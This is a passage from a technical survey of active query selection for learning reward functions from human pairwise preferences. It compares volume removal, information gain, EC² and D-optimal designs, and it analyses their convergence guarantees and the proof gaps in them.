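| 150 | −0.223 | −0.368 |

The subspace method did as well with five samples as with 150, but its performance barely depends on which questions it asks, so this doesn't show that five samples are enough to choose good ones. The ensemble improved with more networks, but it also averages their predictions, so the improvement may come from better predictions rather than better questions.

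Most of these results come from simulated answers generated from a single reward function. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. They attribute this to differences between the people, which can give the belief several peaks that a single Gaussian can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's foundation models.

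## When noisy answers make the objective reward useless questions

Volume removal may lead the learner to ask useless questions, because it gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. This can happen even when the learner has unlimited samples, so it can compute every score exactly, and people answer exactly as the logistic model predicts.

### The identical-options theorem

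If the household robot shows the same movement twice and asks which one the person prefers, the feature difference ψ is zero. The margin is then zero for every w, so the person picks A with probability ½ and their answer contains no information about w.

Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a question with identical options is a global optimum of volume removal. Identical options make P(A | w) equal to ½ for every w, so the predicted probability p̄ is also ½. With two options, the expected removal is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which reaches its maximum of ½ at p̄ = ½. The other version of the score, min(p̄, 1 − p̄), has its maximum at the same point.

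The theorem also covers questions with more than two options. With m options, the expected removal is 1 − Σp̄ᵢ², where p̄ᵢ is the predicted probability that the person picks option i. These probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/m and the expected removal is at most 1 − 1/m. It reaches this maximum when the probabilities are all equal, as they are for m identical options.

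The published proof mistakenly averages the squared probabilities over the belief instead of squaring the averages. This doesn't affect the result, because the upper limit is 1 − 1/m either way, but the published expression isn't the expected removal. It gives a score of 0 to an error-free question that splits the belief in half, although the paper correctly describes such a question as another global optimum.

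A question can be useless even when its two options differ. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast to move, with all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely at first. Volume removal would split this range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, but few people could tell the difference.

### A guarantee that holds while nothing is learned

An error-free answer removes mass only from the weight vectors it rules out, but a noisy answer shrinks the mass at every w, including the true one. Rescaling then undoes any shrinkage that was equal everywhere. When a question offers two identical options, each answer halves the mass at every w, and rescaling returns the belief to exactly what it was. Twenty such questions remove 99.9999% of the mass without changing the learner's belief.

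No strategy removes more mass on average than repeatedly offering identical options. After k questions there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and the mass left after each sequence equals the probability of that sequence. The expected mass left is therefore the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 2⁻ᵏ. Identical options achieve this minimum, so a learner that offers only identical options matches the best adaptive strategy in the convergence theorem, and the theorem holds.

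Other questions satisfy the guarantee almost as easily. If w and ψ each have length at most 1, no answer has a probability above 0.73 under any w, so each answer leaves at most 73% of the mass. Ten answers leave at most 4.4%, so any ten questions, however badly chosen, remove more than 95% of the volume. In the earlier example, the theorem guaranteed only that greedy selection would remove that much within 60 questions.

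*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the journal version of the 2019 work, acknowledges that the guarantee applies to the distribution before rescaling and is therefore little indication of how well the robot learns.

### An approximation that blocks the failure

The learner in Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper approximates the logistic probabilities by min(1, exp(I·w·ψ)), where I is +1 if the person answers A and −1 if they answer B.

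| Margin w·ψ | Answer | Logistic likelihood | Simplified likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A or B | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.27 | 0.37 |

With the simplified likelihood, an answer about identical options multiplies the mass at every w by 1. It removes no volume, so the question gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest.

The simplified likelihood also makes the score depend on how decisively the person can answer. The next table shows this for two equally probable weight vectors with opposite margins. The volume-removal columns give the removal for whichever answer removes less.

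| Margins under the two vectors | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, simplified | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| +1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 bits |
| +3 and −3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 bits |

The simplified score ranks these questions in the same order as information gain, while the logistic score gives them all the same value. The 2018 theorem assumes that the approximation causes no error, so it leaves out the part of the method that would prevent identical options. Its proof also doesn't apply to the simplified score, because the harmonic-mean formula for diminishing returns requires the two likelihoods for a question to add up to 1, and under that score they no longer do.

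This explanation is a calculation from the formulas, not an experimental finding. It applies only if the learner uses the simplified likelihood both to score questions and to update its belief. Bıyık and Sadigh introduce this simplification for sampling, but they write the score with the same symbol, p(I | w).

Bıyık and colleagues give a different reason why volume removal had worked in practice. The score has many local peaks, and they argue that the search tends to stop at one, where the question may be more informative than the one at the global optimum. This could happen to a learner that searches the continuous space, but not to one that scores every question in a pool, because that learner always finds the highest score in the pool.

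In a pool, near-identical options may be too rare to matter. Under the logistic model, a question scores close to the maximum if ψ is almost zero or almost at right angles to the average w. With d evenly spread features and a small tolerance η, the share of questions that qualify because ψ is almost zero is roughly proportional to ηᵈ, while the share that qualify by their angle is proportional to η. For five features and η = 0.01, these shares are of the order of 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100. Most of the top-scoring questions in a pool of 500,000 would therefore offer a real choice, although the clearer ones would not score higher.

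To find out which explanation matters most, researchers could run the same search with both likelihoods and count the near-identical pairs.

### What information gain rewards

Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, h(p̄), minus the person's own, E[h(P(A | w))]. When the options are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. When the learner can't predict the answer but the person would be almost certain of it, the first term is 1 bit and the second is close to zero, so the gain is close to 1 bit. Bıyık and colleagues call this second kind of question "easy questions" and point out that information gain favours them without a separate term for ease.

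Their argument works best while the belief is broad. Once the belief is narrow, the information gain is approximately

P(1 − P)·Var(w·ψ) / (2 ln 2) bits

where P is the probability of answer A at the centre of the belief and Var(w·ψ) is the variance of the margin across the belief. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.045 at a margin of 3. For the same variance, a near-tie therefore provides over five times as much information, so late in learning, information gain also favours questions that people find hard.

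The two options in these questions must differ clearly in their features, unlike the near-ties of volume removal, because the variance is large only if ψ is long in a direction where w is still uncertain. Someone may find a fast movement close to the obstacles and a slow one far from them equally good, but their choice still shows how they weigh speed against clearance.

### The guarantee claimed for information gain

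Bıyık and colleagues also claimed a convergence guarantee for the new score. In Theorem 2, they assume a finite set of questions and ignore sampling error. According to the theorem, greedy selection gains at least 1 − ε times as much information as the optimal sequence of questions if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many.

This would be a much stronger guarantee than the one for volume. If the optimal sequence gains 20 bits, 95% of that is 19 bits, while removing 95% of the volume with error-free answers gains only 4.3 bits.

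The proof is three sentences long. Its first step is the claim that the total information gain, the mutual information between w and the answers, is submodular and never falls as questions are added. It then cites the 1978 greedy bound of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

For a fixed list of questions, this is correct. The information from a list S is

I(S) = H(all answers to S) − Σ H(answer to question i | w)

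The logistic model makes the answers independent once w is known, so the subtracted part is a sum in which each question's contribution doesn't depend on which others are chosen. The first part has diminishing returns because knowing other answers can't, on average, make the next one harder to predict. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves the 1 − 1/e guarantee for greedy selection in this kind of setting, where the algorithm picks a set of observations in advance.

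But the robot sees each answer before it chooses the next question. To compare it with the best adaptive strategy, the proof requires adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks. The earlier 63° question example showed this for error-free answers, and the problem remains with noisy ones. Suppose the robot assigns 99% probability to one weight vector and 1% to the only alternative. It can repeatedly ask a question for which the two vectors imply opposite correct answers, and the person answers correctly 90% of the time under either vector.

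| Situation | Probability | Belief in the two vectors | Gain from the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 99% and 1% | 0.025 bits |
| After the expected answer | 89.2% | 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.003 bits |
| After the unlikely answer | 10.8% | 91.7% and 8.3% | 0.181 bits |

The average gain from the second answer is 0.022 bits, slightly less than from the first, as submodularity requires. But when the first answer is the unlikely one, the second answer's average gain is seven times the first's. An answer that contradicts a confident belief makes the learner less certain, so the next answer can resolve more uncertainty.

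Theorem 2 is therefore true only if "the optimal sequence" means the best list of k questions fixed in advance. The greedy argument for volume removal then also works for information, because the list can add at most k times as much information as the best single question available now. The argument fails if the optimal sequence can adapt to the answers, because its later questions may gain more information than any question available now.

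The journal version drops the theorem and says that information gain has no theoretical guarantee because it is not adaptive submodular. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the guarantee relative to the best fixed list of questions still holds.

The same gap affects a stopping rule in the 2019 paper. Each question has a cost, measured in bits, and under Theorem 3 the robot should stop if and only if no question is expected to gain more than it costs. In the example above, suppose a question costs 0.03 bits. The first gains only 0.025, so under the rule the robot stops at once. But the robot could ask the first question and continue only if it gets the unlikely answer. The first question then loses 0.005 bits, and the second gains a net 0.151 bits with a probability of 10.8%, which adds 0.016. This plan has an expected net gain of about 0.011 bits, so stopping is not optimal. The proof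 doesn't cover such plans because it assumes a fixed number of further questions.

### A score that keeps the guarantee

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) designed a different score instead of repairing the proof for information gain. Their method starts with a finite list of hypotheses sorted into classes, and the learner only has to find the right class. A class might contain all weight vectors that lead the robot to the same movement.

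The method draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. Each time, the learner asks the question that cuts the most weight on average, and it stops when no edges are left. Golovin and colleagues call this equivalence class edge cutting, or EC².

As an artificial example, suppose a person may like or dislike speed and may like or dislike clearance, with all four combinations equally likely. The designer only wants to know whether the person feels the same way about both. Neither a question about speed nor one about clearance provides any information about this on its own, but together they settle it. A learner that maximises information about the class would score both questions zero and prefer any question that provides even 0.01 bits. EC² starts with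 four edges of equal weight. An error-free answer about speed leaves one hypothesis in each class, with one edge between them, so it cuts three quarters of the weight.

Golovin and colleagues show that volume removal can also do badly when the goal is only to identify which class the correct hypothesis belongs to. In their example, n hypotheses are equally likely, and each question tests for one of them. Only the last hypothesis is in a different class, so one question about it is enough. Generalised binary search gives every question the same score and may need n/2 questions on average.

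They prove that the EC² score is adaptive submodular and derive from this that EC² asks at most 2·ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions on average as the best strategy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 14.8. However, the derivation uses the average-cost theorem of Golovin and Krause, whose proof contained an error. The later bound by Al-Thani and colleagues gives a factor four times as large, or about 59 for the same 1,000 hypotheses.

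To handle noise, Golovin and colleagues turn each hypothesis into many error-free copies, one for each pattern of mistakes the person might make. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely weight vectors and a pool of 500,000 questions, and the person would answer exactly one question wrongly. Each vector then has 500,000 copies, and the factor is 41. If the best strategy needs 15 questions on average, EC² needs at most about 620, or 2,460 with the later bound.

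With logistic answers the bound is useless, because it allows more questions than the pool contains. The person could give either answer to every question, so a pool of K questions has 2ᴷ possible answer patterns. The least likely pattern has a probability of at most 2⁻ᴷ, which makes the factor at least 1.39K + 1. But this model treats the answer to each question as fixed, so repeating a question is pointless and no learner needs more than K questions.

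*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise can also leave the learner unable to cut every edge between the original hypotheses, even if it asks every question. Golovin and colleagues therefore aim only to reach the decision the learner would make if it had the answers to the whole pool.

They tested a faster approximation, EffECXtive, on a task very similar to preference learning. Simulated people chose between pairs of lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and the learner had to work out which of four economic theories described their choices. The answers followed the logistic model. Over 1,000 simulated runs, EffECXtive identified the theory significantly more accurately than information gain, which did better than random questions.

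Uncertainty sampling, which asks the question whose answer is least predictable, did significantly worse than choosing questions at random. With two possible answers, it ranks questions exactly as volume removal does under the logistic model, so this 2010 result was an early sign of the problem that Bıyık and colleagues identified in 2019. Generalised binary search also did worse than random. EffECXtive's advantage was less robust, since information gain did marginally better when the theories' parameters were also uncertain.

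### When greedy information gain is nearly optimal

Another approach is to keep information gain and find a condition under which greedy selection works well, as Chen, Hassani, Karbasi and Krause do in *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015). They model noise as a channel that may change the true answer before the learner receives it. If the channel has enough "separability", greedy selection is provably close to optimal, even when errors are persistent. They also give examples in which separability is too small and greedy selection fails to pick informative questions.

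Preference questions can easily violate a condition of this kind. Under the logistic model, a person's answer contradicts their true preference only 5% of the time at a margin of 3, but 49.8% of the time at a margin of 0.01. At the smaller margin, the learner receives almost the same mix of answers whichever option the person prefers. As the learner's belief narrows, the margins of the questions that divide it most evenly approach zero.

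*Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* instead assumes that the learner always has a question with a predicted probability of "yes" within δ of one half. It covers error-free answers and answers that are wrong at a constant rate. When answers are error-free, the assumption ensures that every question chosen by information gain provides at least h(½ + δ) bits, so the average number of questions is at most the initial entropy divided by h(½ + δ). For an initial entropy of 10 bits, this bound is 10.3 questions when δ = 0.1 and 21.3 when δ = 0.4.

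Under the logistic model, the error rate isn't constant, and a predicted probability close to one half isn't enough to make a question informative. When the two options are identical, the predicted probability is exactly one half, but the answer provides no information. A similar guarantee for preferences would also have to limit how close the questions can be to ties.

Greedy selection may still work well where no theorem applies. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) notes that Chen and colleagues' proof needs specific assumptions about the distribution, but finds that greedy selection performs well on many real datasets. The paper studies which features to measure before making a prediction, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences.

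### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. They drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1, generated answers from the logistic model, and chose questions from a pool of 500,000 using 100 samples of w. Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in every task. It also did better in three of the tasks when the learner searched the continuous space instead, so the choice of pool doesn't explain the result. Because both scores used the logistic likelihood, the comparison doesn't show how volume removal would do with the simplified one.

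Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions than to the volume-removal questions, and slightly fewer than to random ones. The difference was largest early in learning. This fits the calculation above, in which information gain favours near-ties once the belief is narrow.

Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer "About Equal", which improved volume removal but didn't close the gap. They correctly say that this option stops identical pairs from being the global optimum, but these pairs still score close to the maximum. With their settings, the three answers to an identical pair have probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, which gives an expected removal of 0.64, compared with a maximum of 0.67 for three answers. A question with margins of +3 and −3 under two equally probable weight vectors scores 0.59, so volume removal still ranks the identical pair above a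 question that the person could answer easily.

The extra option helped information gain as well, even when the learner didn't know how large a difference each user could perceive. In a separate test, a learner that ignored every "About Equal" answer learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, which shows that these answers are themselves informative.

The stopping rule worked well in simulation despite the gap in its proof. Bıyık and colleagues set the cost of a question using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. In every task, the robot stopped when its total information minus costs was close to the maximum. Plans that become worthwhile only after a surprising answer apparently made little difference in these tasks.

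The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, rated from 1 to 7 | Information gain easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005) |
| Pairs that participants couldn't tell apart | Fewer with information gain in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) |
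| Preferred final behaviour | Information gain preferred in driving and tossing (p < 0.05) |

The last result is the most important for a robot's owner because it concerns behaviour instead of weights. The participants were real people whose answers may not have followed the logistic model, so the advantage of information gain doesn't seem to require a perfect model. But the samples were small, and Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. Information gain was the better of the two scores for these users, but the study didn't test random questions, so it can't show how many answers information gain saves compared with choosing questions at random.

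## How fast learning can go when the noise is known

Greedy selection by information gain has no general guarantee relative to the best adaptive strategy, because information gain is not adaptive submodular. But for particular noise models, researchers have proved how fast the learner's uncertainty falls with the number of answers, without needing to compare it with an unknown best strategy. All these results assume that the learner knows how often people make errors. The rates differ enormously, mainly because some results assume a fixed error rate while others let errors become more frequent the closer the two options are in value.

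### Searching for a number with unreliable answers

Suppose a robot's owner has an ideal speed for it, somewhere between 0 and 1. The learner can ask whether the ideal speed is above any value it chooses, and each answer is wrong with a known probability p, independently of the others. Ordinary halving works badly here because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the ideal speed. With p = 0.1, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong.

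Noisy binary search instead maintains a belief and always uses its median for the next question. If the belief starts out uniform, the first question is whether the ideal speed is above 0.5. If the owner says yes, the upper half gets a probability of 0.9 and the lower half keeps 0.1. The median moves to 0.72, which is the next value to test. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will shift probability back to the lower half.

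Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version of this method on a grid in 1974. They proved that after n answers, the probability of an error larger than Δ is at most

[(1 − Δ)/Δ] · [½ + √(p(1 − p))]ⁿ

For p = 0.1, the second bracket is 0.8. Then 35 questions are enough to find the speed within 0.01 with 95% confidence, compared with six if the owner never makes a mistake. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes about ten more questions, so the error still falls exponentially.

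Information theory sets a bound on how much better any other method could do. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most C = 1 − h(p) bits, the channel capacity. The table shows how many answers it takes at this rate to gain eight bits, which was enough to place w within 1° in the circle example.

| Error rate p | Capacity in bits | Answers for eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
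| 5% | 0.71 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 15 |
| 27% | 0.16 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 275 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 27,700 |

Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman proved that asking about the median is optimal for this kind of noise. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) explains that this means no adaptive plan can achieve a lower expected entropy after a fixed number of questions. The median question splits the belief in half, so it gains exactly C bits each time, whatever the earlier answers were.

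*Collaborative 20 Questions* extends the result to several people with different error rates. According to the summary in *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013), together they can contribute at most the sum of their capacities. Three people with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% provide at most 0.93 bits per round. Asking all three at once is as efficient as asking them in turn. This is much better than the convergence theorem's guarantee for batches, which is weaker by a factor of b, but it requires more flexible questions. The second question has to halve both of the regions that the first might leave, so it may have to be whether the speed is in either the first or the third quarter of the range, which a comparison between two options usually can't express.

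A learner may also know a limit on the number of errors instead of their rate. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) studies a game of twenty questions in which at most k answers are false. If item x has probability μ(x), the best strategy needs roughly H(μ) + k·H₂(μ) questions on average, where H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)). For a million equally likely items, H is about 20 and H₂ is about 4.3, so each false answer allowed adds about four questions. The paper also shows that a strategy can come close to the best average using only questions of the form "is x at most c?"

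### Preferences with a fixed error rate

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for a reward of the form w·Φ with any number of features. They assume that w determines the person's true answer to each question, and that noise then changes this answer with fixed probabilities. In the symmetric case, the person gives the true answer with probability α and otherwise picks one of the options at random. With two options and α = 0.8, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

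Under this assumption, an answer provides as much information about w as about the true answer to that one question. The expected information gain therefore depends only on how the question splits the belief. It never exceeds C per question, or K·C over K questions. A greedy learner that can always find the ideal split achieves this limit, so it is as good as the best adaptive strategy over any number of questions. In the convergence theorem for volume removal, the greedy learner may need ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy.

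With a continuous belief and unrestricted questions, the best question is always worth C, so choosing one question to set up a better one later gains nothing. The earlier example, where a surprising answer made the next question more valuable, was different because no question could split the belief evenly.

When the learner can construct any pair of options, an even split always exists, because the learner can turn ψ gradually until the majority of the belief switches from A to B. Pallone and colleagues prove a similar result for questions with more than two options. If the noise is asymmetric, for example because people tend to pick whichever option they see first, the most informative split may be uneven. Such a split isn't always available, because when the belief is symmetric about the origin, every boundary through the origin cuts it in half.

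With a finite set of options, the learner may have to ask a question that splits its belief less evenly. Pallone and colleagues show that the information lost is roughly proportional to the square of the split's distance from the ideal. At an error rate of 10%, an even split yields 0.53 bits, a 60:40 split 0.51, and a 90:10 split only 0.21. With a large pool of options, the learner therefore loses little information per question until few of the boundaries between options still divide its remaining belief.

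These results concern the entropy of w, and a low entropy doesn't guarantee good predictions. However, Pallone and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of new comparisons that the learner gets wrong, and this bound increases with the entropy. In their simulations, choosing questions by entropy did about as well as choosing them to reduce wrong predictions directly, and took far less computing time.

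The fixed error rate is the weak point because it implies that someone can choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s as reliably as between 1 and 9 m/s. Under the logistic model, the questions that split a narrow belief evenly are near-ties, so the rate of C bits per answer is no longer achievable.

### What a near-tie costs

At a small margin m, the logistic probability of the right answer is about ½ + m/4. If the learner asks the same question n times, the random error in the share of right answers is about 1/(2√n). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, m/4 must be at least 1.64 times this error, which means that

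n ≈ 10.8/m²

| Margin | Probability of the right answer | Answers for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 108,000 |

A margin one tenth the size therefore requires a hundred times as many answers. On the circle, the margins of a halving question shrink in proportion to the remaining arc, so each halving requires about four times as many answers as the one before. The error in w then falls like 1/√n instead of exponentially. The learner can delay this by showing options that differ more, since a longer ψ means larger margins, but the robot's possible movements limit how much the options can differ.

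### A bound for logistic noise

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove a bound that includes this effect. They represent each item, such as a dish, as a point in d dimensions, and the person's ideal as another point w. People tend to prefer the nearer of two items. For items p and q, the probability of choosing p is

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(a·w − b)))

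Here a = 2(p − q), b = ‖p‖² − ‖q‖², and κ measures how reliably people answer that question. The boundary lies midway between the two items and doesn't have to pass through the origin.

Canal and colleagues ask about the direction in which the belief has the largest variance, and place the boundary so that both answers are equally likely. In the example where the learner knew the balance between speed and clearance but nothing about quietness, this rule would ask about quietness next. For a belief that starts out uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, the expected number of questions is

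O( d·log(1/ε) + d²·log(1/ε) / (ε·k_min²) )

The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The symbols are:

- *ε* is the target. The learner stops when |Σ|^(1/d) < ε, where |Σ| is the determinant of the belief's covariance matrix. For a round belief, this means a variance of ε in every direction, or a typical error of √ε.
- *k_min* is the smallest value of κ‖a‖ among the questions asked. It measures how quickly answers become reliable as w moves away from the boundary.

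The proof uses the fact that a belief with high entropy must be wide in at least one direction. An equiprobable question in that direction yields at least a minimum amount of information. The total entropy to remove is of order d·log(1/ε), and dividing it by this minimum gain per question gives the bound. When the belief is narrow, the minimum gain is proportional to k_min² times the variance, which is why ε and k_min² appear in the bound's denominator. The logistic model keeps the belief log-concave, and for such beliefs low entropy implies low volume.

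Canal and colleagues also prove that any strategy needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions. This lower bound matches the upper bound without noise, when the upper bound's second term vanishes, but the two are far apart with noise. The gap arises because the lower bound uses only the fact that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so it does not depend on k_min. They suspect that the lower bound lacks a noise penalty only because of how they analysed the problem, and that noise limits every strategy.

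Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, gives a rough estimate of how many answers the learner needs. If every question has κ‖a‖ = k_min, each answer provides at most k_min²/4 units of information, which the learner must divide among d directions. The learner therefore needs about 4d/(ε·k_min²) answers. By this estimate, the number of answers must grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the upper bound is too high by at most a factor of about d·log(1/ε), ignoring constants.

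Those constants are large. In two dimensions, with k_min = 10 and ε = 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 in a unit square), the lower bound is three questions and the Fisher estimate is eight, but the more precise version of the upper bound is about 120,000.

In practice the method learns much faster than that. Canal and colleagues tested it on a map of 10,000 foods they built from almost a million similarity judgements. In four dimensions, with 80 questions per simulated user, it performed about as well as choosing questions by information gain and clearly better than choosing them at random. Random questions also beat Jamieson and Nowak's active ranking algorithm, even though that algorithm repeated each question and took a majority vote. The random learner had the advantage of using the noise model to interpret the answers.

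The theorem controls only the volume of the belief, so the belief may still be long and thin. It also requires the learner to choose b freely, which the reward model w·Φ doesn't allow. If the learner is most uncertain about the length of w, the question in the direction of largest variance has a fairly predictable answer, and the learner can't shift the boundary to make it less predictable.

### What active questions gain in the long run

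Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, asks what happens to information gain after very many answers. His first theorem says that the belief converges to the true parameters if four conditions hold:

1. The set of possible parameters is compact, so it is bounded and includes its boundary.
2. The logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a limited rate as the parameters change.
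3. The initial belief gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true parameters.
4. For every wrong parameter value, at least one available question would produce a different mix of answers.

Logistic preferences with a bounded w meet the first two conditions. Error-free answers violate the second, because the probability of an answer jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary. The fourth condition fails if the robot can compare only equally quiet movements.

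The second theorem adds smoothness conditions and requires that some mix of questions provides Fisher information in every direction. As the number of answers n grows, the belief then approaches a normal distribution with covariance C⁻¹/n, where C is the average Fisher information per answer. Greedy information gain ends up with the mix of questions that maximises the determinant of C, which makes the volume of the belief as small as possible. Choosing questions at random usually leaves a larger volume.

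However, the advantage is only a constant factor. Suppose that 90% of a pool's questions concern speed, 10% concern clearance, and all are near-ties. Random selection then gets 90% of its answers about speed, while the best mix is half about each. Random selection therefore needs √(0.25/0.09), or about 1.7, times as many answers to reach the same volume. With either method, the error after n answers shrinks like 1/√n. Without noise, choosing the questions could reduce the number needed exponentially.

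### Designs for language-model data

Paninski's limit is a classical object in statistics called a D-optimal design. A learner can aim for it directly by deciding beforehand what share πᵢ of the answers to spend on each question i. For pairs, it maximises

log det( Σᵢ πᵢ·ψᵢψᵢᵀ )

This is a concave problem, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. By Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem, the same shares also minimise the largest prediction variance over all questions in the pool. If every question in the pool has P(1 − P) ≥ κ, the variance of any estimated margin after n answers is approximately at most d/(κn), regardless of the pool's size.

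Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend D-optimal designs to lists of answers that people rate or rank. One application is training reward models for language models. They bound both the error in the predicted rewards and the number of misordered answers. They believe their method is near-optimal but prove no matching lower bound. The design stays fixed as the ratings or rankings come in.

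Their method requires the lists in advance. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) lets the learner choose which K of N items to show together, which makes the design much harder to compute. With N = 100, there are 161,700 possible sets of three and 75 million sets of five, and the design must give each set its own share. The paper therefore uses a randomised version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves the design step by step without writing out the whole problem.

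### The flat tails of the logistic curve

The factor κ in the variance bound becomes a problem when rewards differ widely. At a large margin, almost everyone gives the same answer, so each answer gives little information about the margin's size. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, and P(1 − P) shrinks roughly like exp(−m). The table shows how many answers the bound requires for a standard error of 0.1 in every margin, with five features.

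| Largest margin in the pool | Smallest P(1 − P) | Answers required by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 11 million |

These factors are often too pessimistic because the bound treats every answer as no more informative than the answer to the most one-sided question. A good design rarely asks one-sided questions. The slowdown is real only if the pool contains no closer comparisons that reveal the same weights, or if the learner needs the exact size of a large margin.

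*Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen et al., 2025) removes the exponential factor when the language model generates new responses during learning. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to maximise a reward learned from comparisons. The paper's algorithm compares new responses with reference responses that it gradually improves. Comparing two good responses is more informative than comparing a good one with a bad one, because the margin is small and the winner is less predictable. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range. This guarantee concerns the quality of the model's responses, not the accuracy of w, and it doesn't help when someone else has already collected the response pairs.

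### Getting the sign of every comparison right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the preferred response in every pair from a fixed pool. A pair needs no more answers once all its plausible margins lie on the same side of zero, however wide their range. This is true of a pair whose margin is between 1 and 5, but not of one whose margin is between −0.1 and 0.2. D-optimal designs are based only on the width of the range, so they may collect more answers for the first pair.

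Let λⱼ be the share of answers spent on question j, and let H be the resulting average Fisher information, Σⱼ λⱼ·Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)·ψⱼψⱼᵀ. The ideal design minimises the worst ratio of squared uncertainty to squared margin:

ρ* = min over λ of max over i of (ψᵢᵀH⁻¹ψᵢ) / (w·ψᵢ)²

The denominator distinguishes this design from earlier ones. Every margin in the pool must be non-zero, because an exact tie would make ρ* infinite.

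The learner doesn't know w, so the algorithm works in rounds. It first collects answers to get a rough estimate of w. In each round, it computes a design from the latest estimate, asks enough questions to reach a target precision, and drops the pairs whose estimated margin is larger than that precision. The target halves each round. When no pairs are left, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for data it selected using earlier answers.

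The final model gets every pair in the pool right with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in the number of answers is ρ* times logarithmic factors that depend on the smallest margin, the pool size and δ. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of answers that any equally reliable method needs. If no margin exceeds B, ρ* is at most 1/(8κ) times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, where κ is P(1 − P) at margin B. The reward range therefore still matters, because this factor is 2.8 for B = 3, 19 for B = 5 and about 2,750 for B = 10.

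For large margins, the upper bound is loose. With a single question of margin 10, ρ* is 220, while the quantity in the lower bound is only 1.4. Two or three answers would normally be enough to find the sign of the margin, but ρ* measures how hard it is to estimate the margin's value.

The near-optimality result covers only the main term. The initial phase adds a term of order d²/κ with a large constant. For five features, 1,000 pairs, margins of up to 1 and δ = 0.05, this phase alone would take more than a million answers.

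Small margins also require many answers. If 1,000 pairs have margins spread evenly between −1 and 1, the smallest is typically about 0.001 in size, and finding its sign by majority vote would take about 11 million answers. Asking about other pairs doesn't avoid this problem, because the answers must still determine the margin to within 0.001. Yet choosing the wrong response in such a pair loses only 0.001 of reward. Zhao and Jun defend the strict target by arguing that a reward model should do more than pick the best response. A learner could keep most of this benefit with fewer answers by ignoring pairs with margins below, say, 0.1.

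Zhao and Jun propose a simpler greedy rule for practical use. It chooses the pair with the largest value of the confidence interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated margin. The rule can be used without knowing κ, but they analyse it only in one example, where each of d questions tests a different weight. All margins are 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule based only on uncertainty keeps repeating all d questions until the hardest is settled, which takes of the order of d/ε² answers. The greedy rule drops the easy questions early and needs of the order of d + 1/ε² answers. With d = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 316,000 answers for the uncertainty rule and 55,000 for the greedy rule.

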